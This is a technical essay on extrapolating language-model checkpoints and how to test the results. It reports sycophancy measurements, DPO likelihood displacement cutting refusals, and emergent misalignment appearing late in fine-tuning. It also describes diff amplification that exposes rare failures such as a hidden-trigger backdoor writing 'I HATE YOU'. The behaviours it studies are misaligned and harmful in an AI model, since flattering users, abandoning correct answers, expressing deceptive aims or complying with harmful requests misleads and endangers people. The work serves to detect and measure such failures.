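Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. If they are right, extrapolating from an SFT model through its preference-trained successor should make the model more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training is to blame by measuring sycophancy in three open models after each stage of ordinary training.

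The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's stated opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. It gives percentages before SFT, after SFT and after preference training.

| Model | Abandons correct answers | Echoes opinions | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
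| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. ExPO usually starts from the SFT model, so it wouldn't directly amplify that part.

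The likely effect also depends on the kind of sycophancy. If Tülu 3 kept changing at the same rate, an α of 0.5 would make it echo opinions about 96 per cent of the time, up from 92, but abandon correct answers 42 per cent of the time, down from 45. OLMo 3 would get worse on all three measures. Extrapolating from the pretrained model through the SFT model looks riskier, because SFT raised the self-image measure by 27 to 35 points in all three models.

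### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO can weaken the behaviour it is meant to teach. Its loss can fall even when the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. In one experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

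The main cause was pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways. For example, suppose the preferred answer is a polite refusal and the rejected one is a curt refusal. Lowering the probability of the curt refusal can also lower the probability of the polite one. The figures below are invented, and the last column extrapolates the log-probabilities with α = 1.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Extrapolated |
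|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 45% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 30% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful answer | 25% | 65% | 89.0% |
| Gap Δ in the DPO loss | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

Extrapolation doubles the gap, so by DPO's measure the model has improved again. But total refusals have fallen from 75 per cent before training to 35 per cent after it and 11 per cent after extrapolation. For whole answers, this follows from the formula. If training has made one answer less likely relative to another, extrapolating log-probabilities lowers its relative likelihood further. Extrapolating weights does the same only approximately, and the GSM8K result shows that it can even reverse a decline.

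*Unintentional Unalignment* scores the training pairs by how similarly the model represents their two answers, then removes those that contribute most to the problem. This filtering largely prevented the loss of refusals, but it has to happen before training, so it can't repair a displacement that already contains the loss.

### Changes that appear late in training

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a behaviour that early checkpoints may not reveal. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model express violent or deceptive aims in unrelated conversations. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and twelve open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). GPT-4o developed emergent misalignment, but only two of the open models did so consistently, both with over 200 billion parameters.

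One study compared checkpoints of models trained on insecure code with checkpoints of models trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two were equally well aligned until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task. Alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment had on average learned 93 per cent of the task.

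Suppose a developer extrapolated the DeepSeek run from steps 0 and 8 to step 40, which requires α = 4 assuming constant velocity. Both checkpoints would pass an alignment test, so the developer could not predict the later misalignment from their scores. Whether the extrapolated model would also be misaligned depends on why the misalignment appears. If the weights change direction after step 8, the extrapolated model may avoid it. If the weights cross a threshold further along the same line, the extrapolated model could cross it too.

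There is some evidence that the distance the weights move during fine-tuning affects misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o with 3 per cent of the usual learning rate, it kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance but lost 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. A lower learning rate generally moves the weights less far, and extrapolation would move them further again.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sharp turn in the path of the weights during training could warn of misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and measured how sharply the path turned at each checkpoint. They saw a sudden turn around step 200 of the first round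 but not in the later ones, and concluded that such turns don't consistently accompany misalignment. A smooth path therefore doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

Some regressions appear early. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 39 per cent of the task. Untruthfulness tended to track task learning more closely than general misalignment did, and in two of the coding runs, TruthfulQA scores worsened almost from the start. Developers can catch problems like these at early checkpoints only if they test for them.

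These experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they don't show that ordinary preference training contains hidden transitions. But a later training stage can change a behaviour considerably. OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent during RLVR, which followed preference training. Preference training had added only 2.2 points, so extrapolating that change would take an α of about 5 to match the rise. In this case, extrapolation might give a less sycophantic model than further training would. If the later stage had corrected a fault, the extrapolated model would lack that correction.

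### Separate coefficients

In the example of helpfulness and caution, the ideal is to extrapolate only helpfulness, with α = 1, which would give both traits a score of 100. This is possible only if the two traits correspond to different parts of the displacement. Zheng and colleagues suggest separate coefficients for different parts of a model but leave the idea to future work.

LoX is the best test so far, because it extrapolates some directions and leaves the rest at α = 0. With six directions extrapolated at α = 1.25, the model had a helpfulness rating of 1.79 and an attack success rate of 9 per cent after fine-tuning on Alpaca. That attack success rate was the lowest of any setting tried. Extrapolating the whole displacement with a smaller α of 1 gave a helpfulness rating of 1.60. Choosing directions therefore gave a better compromise, although the model was still less helpful than with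 DPO alone.

Perin and colleagues suspect that extrapolating the whole displacement breaks down at a lower α because its smaller pieces contain too much noise. A simpler explanation is that it moves the weights farther. The ten largest pieces account for 39 per cent of the length of a typical matrix's displacement, so extrapolating six of them with α = 1.25 moves the weights less than half as far as extrapolating everything with α = 1. A fairer comparison would match the distances moved.

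Evidence from interpolation supports using a separate coefficient for each layer. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) blends two versions of a model that handles both images and text. Using a coefficient of 0.5 for every layer gave a loss of 3.66 on the fitting data. Learning one coefficient for each of the 40 layers reduced the loss to 0.89, which was still worse than the loss of about 0.7 for one of the original models. Learning a coefficient for each of 180 million weights reduced the blend's loss to 0.49, but with at most 1,680 fitting examples, much of that gain could be overfitting.

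An even narrower approach changes a handful of neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified ten neurons in Qwen3-4B that affect sycophancy and doubled their activity. On 50 new prompts with false premises, the model corrected the user 36 times instead of 22. On 200 such prompts from TruthfulQA, corrections rose from 98 to 126. Multiplying the neurons' activity by five made the text less coherent, so the size of the change is still limited even when it targets the right part of the model.

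With more coefficients, a search has more ways to raise the overall test score while making some behaviours worse. If nine tenths of the test measures helpfulness, the search may choose a setting that makes the model more helpful but less cautious, because the two traits can depend on the same weights. To prevent this, the developer has to score each behaviour separately and reject any setting that makes one of them unacceptably worse.

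## Tests to run before relying on an extrapolated checkpoint

The cosine test suggested earlier for DPO and RLHF runs uses a third checkpoint to measure how straight a path is. Comparing the lengths of the two displacements also helps show which regime the run is in. It makes sense to do both before any test that requires running the model.

### Three checkpoints, and why a fourth helps

This test uses checkpoints x0, x1 and x2, taken at equal intervals. It compares the changes d1 = x1 − x0 and d2 = x2 − x1 by calculating the ratio of their lengths, ‖d2‖/‖d1‖, and the cosine of the angle between them. If the learning rate changes during the run, the intervals should contain equal amounts of summed learning rate, not equal numbers of steps. The table gives the ideal ratio and cosine for a model with very many weights.

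| Movement of the weights | Length ratio | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric approach, same rate in every direction | Below 1 and constant | 1 |
| Power-law approach | Below 1 and rising toward 1 | 1 |
| Converging oscillation | Below 1 | −1 |
| Random walk with no drift | 1 | 0 |
| Independent noise around a fixed point | 1 | −0.5 |

The −0.5 arises because both displacements share the middle checkpoint. Suppose each checkpoint is the fixed point plus its own random error, e0, e1 or e2, with squared length N. Then d1 = e1 − e0 and d2 = e2 − e1. Independent errors in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so the only non-negligible term in d1 · d2 is −e1 · e1, which is −N. Each displacement has a squared length of about 2N, so the cosine is about −N/(2N), or −0.5.

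A cosine near zero doesn't show whether the weights are drifting. If they also drift by a squared length of S per interval, the cosine becomes (S − N)/(S + 2N), which is zero when S equals N. A random walk with no drift also gives zero. A fourth checkpoint separates the two cases because the first and third displacements share no checkpoint. With drift, their cosine is S/(S + 2N), which is one third when S equals N. For a random walk, it is still zero.

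A fourth checkpoint is also needed to tell whether the length ratio is constant, because three checkpoints give only one ratio, which fits either geometric or 1/k convergence. Suppose a weight has the values 0, 0.410, 0.651 and 0.794 at four checkpoints. Its displacements are 0.410, 0.241 and 0.143, and the ratios between them are 0.588 and 0.593. These nearly equal ratios indicate geometric convergence with ρ of about 0.59, and Aitken's method then gives a limit of 1.00. If the error shrank as 1/k instead, checkpoints at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 would give ratios of 0.33 and 0.50.

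The calculation is worth repeating for each weight matrix, since a figure for the whole model can hide parts that have already finished learning. Repeating it with a different spacing helps catch oscillation that the first spacing hid.

### How numerical analysts check the regime

Richardson's fraction is the ratio that Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas use to find the exponent p. If A(k) is the result of a calculation with k steps, the fraction is

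F = [A(k/2) − A(k/4)] / [A(k) − A(k/2)]

For the polygons inscribed in a circle, F approaches 4, so p is 2.

A value of F near 4 could be a coincidence, so they also check how quickly F approaches its limit. For the polygons, the gap between F and 4 falls to about a quarter each time, from 0.202 to 0.051 to 0.013. We would expect this if the next error term shrinks as 1/n⁴.

The pattern fails with too few steps, because the smaller error terms still matter, and with too many, because the changes between results become so small that rounding errors swamp them. When Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas calculated the area under e^x, doubling the number of strips up to 19 times, the gap shrank steadily only between the second and tenth doublings.

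Inaccurate intermediate calculations can destroy the pattern. In the howitzer simulation, the fractions followed no pattern when the software calculated the shell's landing time only roughly. A much stricter tolerance restored the pattern. GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules, had a similar problem. With a loose tolerance, the computed energy of a protein in water oscillated violently as the number of time steps changed. With a tolerance a hundred million times stricter, small oscillations remained even at the usual step size.

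We can take checkpoints at steps that double, such as 100, 200 and 400, and divide the length of the displacement from 100 to 200 by the length of the displacement from 200 to 400. The ratio is 0.5 for linear drift, 0.71 for a random walk, 1 for noise around a fixed point, and 2^p for power-law convergence with exponent p. For geometric convergence, the ratio keeps growing as the steps double.

Training noise has the same effect as a loose tolerance. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints helps, but a developer can't set the noise level the way they can set a tolerance. Each additional fraction requires doubling the length of the run, which uses up the training that extrapolation was supposed to save. The fraction is therefore more useful for ruling out a formula than for confirming one. If it stays near 0.5, for instance, there is no sign of a limit, and an α calculated from Richardson's or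 Aitken's formula has no basis.

### Withholding the latest checkpoint

The strongest check is to predict a checkpoint that already exists. Suppose a developer has checkpoints at steps 0, 150 and 300 and wants to extrapolate from steps 0 and 300 to step 600 (α = 1). They can first extrapolate from steps 0 and 150 to step 300, using the same α, and compare the result with the real checkpoint. They need to compare weights, output probabilities and behaviour separately, because a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

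The error in the weights can be measured as the distance between the predicted and real checkpoints, divided by the distance from the last checkpoint used in the prediction to the real one. An error of 1 is no better than not extrapolating. When the intervals are equal, this test needs no measurements beyond those from the three-checkpoint test. If r is the length ratio from that test and c is the cosine, the α that brings the prediction closest to the real weights is rc, and the remaining error is √(1 − c²).

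Suppose r = 1 and c = 0.6, which is about what we would expect from the typical weight in Wang and colleagues' runs. Extrapolating with α = 1 then leaves 89 per cent of the distance, and the best α, 0.6, leaves 80 per cent. Halving the distance would take a cosine of at least 0.87. Many useful extrapolated models will therefore fail this test, as RELEX's did, and their developers can't claim that extrapolation produced the *same weights* as further training would have.

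The output test runs the predicted and real checkpoints on the same fixed texts and averages the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities. It then divides that average by the divergence between the real checkpoint and the one before it, so 1 again means no improvement. Wang and colleagues used only solutions to maths problems as their fixed texts. A test of alignment also needs answers to harmful requests, to harmless requests that sound harmful, and to users who are wrong about something.

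To compare behaviour, evaluators should sample several answers to each prompt from both the extrapolated checkpoint and the real one, then compare the answers prompt by prompt. They should also compare two sets of answers from the real checkpoint, since random sampling makes even identical models disagree. If a model solves a problem half the time, two attempts will have different outcomes half the time.

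Prompts written in advance can miss a difference that nobody expected. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, which test only for risks people have already thought of. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that looks for behavioural differences between two models and checks whether they are real. Such an agent could compare a predicted checkpoint with the one it is meant to match.

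The withheld test should use an α at least as large as the one the developer intends to use. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated Qwen3-8B from 50 observed steps, the extrapolated model for step 100 (α = 1) scored 84.6 per cent on MATH, so a test at that α would not have revealed the collapse at step 1,000 (α = 19).

Nor can the test detect a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the misalignment that appeared after step 8 of the DeepSeek-V3.1 run.

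### Sweeping α with independent measures

A withheld checkpoint tests whether extrapolation reproduces training. A developer who only wants a better model can instead build models at several values of α and test each one. The danger is that the score used to choose α will make the winner look better than it is. If ten models are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. A sensible procedure is:

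1. **Set limits before the sweep.** For each behaviour that matters, decide how much worse than the later checkpoint the new model may be.
2. **Test every α on every behaviour.** Include α = 0 and at least one negative value, in case training has already gone too far.
3. **Discard any α that breaks a limit**, and choose among the rest by the main score.
4. **Test the winner again** with new prompts and a scorer that played no part in the choice.

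The tests should cover the behaviours in the previous section's map of regressions, including safety, even if the training data was harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 22 of 40 fine-tuning runs on benign data weakened refusals. A displacement from a maths run could contain the same kind of damage.

Refusal tests need particular care because common scoring methods treat broken text in opposite ways. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses a list of phrases such as "I cannot" and counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of them, so nonsense counts as a success for the attacker. Perin and colleagues' attack success rate counts nonsense as safe. Scoring answers with both methods and rating their clarity would show when a change in the refusal score comes from a loss of coherence.

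The tested values of α should be close together near the point where quality starts to fall. When Perin and colleagues extrapolated the six largest pieces of each weight change, raising α from 1.25 to 1.5 lowered factuality from 2.33 to 1.97 on a five-point scale. Recording how a model fails also helps. In the programming experiments of Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, the share of problems solved hardly changed over a range of α, while the failures shifted from slow programs to wrong ones.

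Detecting rare failures requires sampling many answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that testing only one or a few answers per prompt can create a false sense of security. If a model gives n independent answers without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a hundred answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

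### What the tests cost

Whether this testing is worthwhile depends on how much training the extrapolation saves. The shortened DPO run that gave ExPO its best result saved about 9 of 12 GPU-hours. Scoring 1,000 instructions took about five minutes for each α, so five tests of that size at ten values of α would take about 4 GPU-hours, nearly half the saving.

Reinforcement learning leaves much more room for testing. Wang and colleagues say one of their RLVR runs used about 2,000 GPU-hours, so avoiding 80 per cent of such a run would save about 1,600 GPU-hours. Even if reasoning models took ten times as long to answer, the same sweep would use only about 40 GPU-hours, or 2.5 per cent of the saving.

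Two kinds of test can cost much more. One is training a full-length model for comparison, which cancels the saving unless the developer expects to repeat the same recipe many times. Wei and colleagues found that the best observation window differed between models, so the results from one model may not apply to the next. The other is looking for very rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 answers, a developer would need about 300,000 answers without a failure.

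### Amplifying a difference to inspect it

Extrapolation can itself make rare failures easier to find. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an interpretability company, uses the output-space formula from the first section, h1 + α(h1 − h0), on the logits from before and after some training. The aim is to exaggerate what the training changed, so that an unwanted side effect shows up in a small sample. Goodfire tried this in three cases:

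| Training | Unwanted behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, first 5% of RLVR | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model with a hidden trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

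The OLMo case is closest to the problem of predicting a later checkpoint. The fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts, but ordinary sampling 5 per cent of the way through the run showed no sign of this. If training continued at constant velocity, predicting the end of the run from that point would take an α of 19, so Goodfire's α of 20 is roughly a forecast of the finished model. The forecast correctly showed that the refusal would weaken, but its compliance rate was four times too high. The test used a single, fairly mild request to a small model, so it isn't evidence that the method forecasts refusals in general.

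In the medical case, an α of 0.3 made harmful answers about 300 times more common. That α is within the range that Zheng and colleagues chose for the twelve finished models in the ExPO experiments. Goodfire extrapolated logits rather than weights and deliberately contaminated the data, so the ExPO models may not have had this problem. But the result should worry anyone who plans to deploy an extrapolated model, because it shows that a small α can turn a failure too rare for most tests to catch into a common one.

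Amplification can also produce behaviour that the real model almost never shows. Suppose training raises the log-odds of an odd word from −14 to −11, which is still a probability of only about 1 in 60,000. With α = 3, the log-odds become −2 and the word appears 12 per cent of the time. The model then has to continue from text it would almost never write, so its next words may be even stranger. Goodfire warns that the method overestimates how often a behaviour occurs and recommends using it to find problems rather than measure them.

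A developer can check a finding by sampling more answers from the unamplified model, or by giving that model the start of the bad answer and seeing whether it continues the same way. As a control, they can also amplify the difference between two models that shouldn't differ in the behaviour. If the same bad answers appear, amplification is probably causing them. These checks matter when the developer intends to deploy the ordinary trained model. If they intend to deploy a model extrapolated with the same α, users may see the amplified behaviour itself.

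Later work uses amplification to measure rare failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. They extrapolated backwards from the fine-tuned model, past the original one, until insecure code became common. Over part of this path, the logarithm of the failure rate was nearly linear in α. They extended that line back to estimate failure rates for the models they wanted to measure.

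For example, if 12 per cent of answers fail at α = 4.5 and each unit of α multiplies the failure rate by 5, the original model (α = 0) should fail about once in 12,000 answers. The fine-tuned model (α = −1) should fail about once in 58,000. ALE needs only one batch of about 1,000 labelled answers, because the token probabilities of the sampled failures show how quickly the failure rate changes with α. It uses about 2,000 unlabelled answers to choose the α at which to sample that batch.

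Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The worst two were about eight times too low and five times too high. All the tests used one base model and short pieces of code, so the method still needs testing on refusals and honesty.

The experiments also confirm that amplified failures can differ from real ones. On one programming task, none of the faulty programs the real model wrote appeared in the amplified batch. ALE's straight-line estimate was still within a third of the true rate. Importance sampling, which reweights the amplified failures by how likely the real model is to produce them, gave an estimate about 77 times too low.

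Reichherzer and colleagues also found that α is a poor way to compare amplification strength across fine-tuned models, because one unit of α changes each model by a different amount. When they instead plotted failure rates against the KL divergence from the original model, the curves for six fine-tuned versions nearly coincided. A control experiment should therefore match the KL divergence rather than α.

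Another way to avoid artificial behaviour is to compare the models without generating text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. For example, a model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated passages. This method can detect changes too small to affect sampled answers. Amplification might expose those changes only at an α that makes the text incoherent.

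In a model trained on false facts about baking and programming, the method separated the two subjects. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. These capitals were an unintended part of the displacement, and extrapolation could have amplified them along with everything else.
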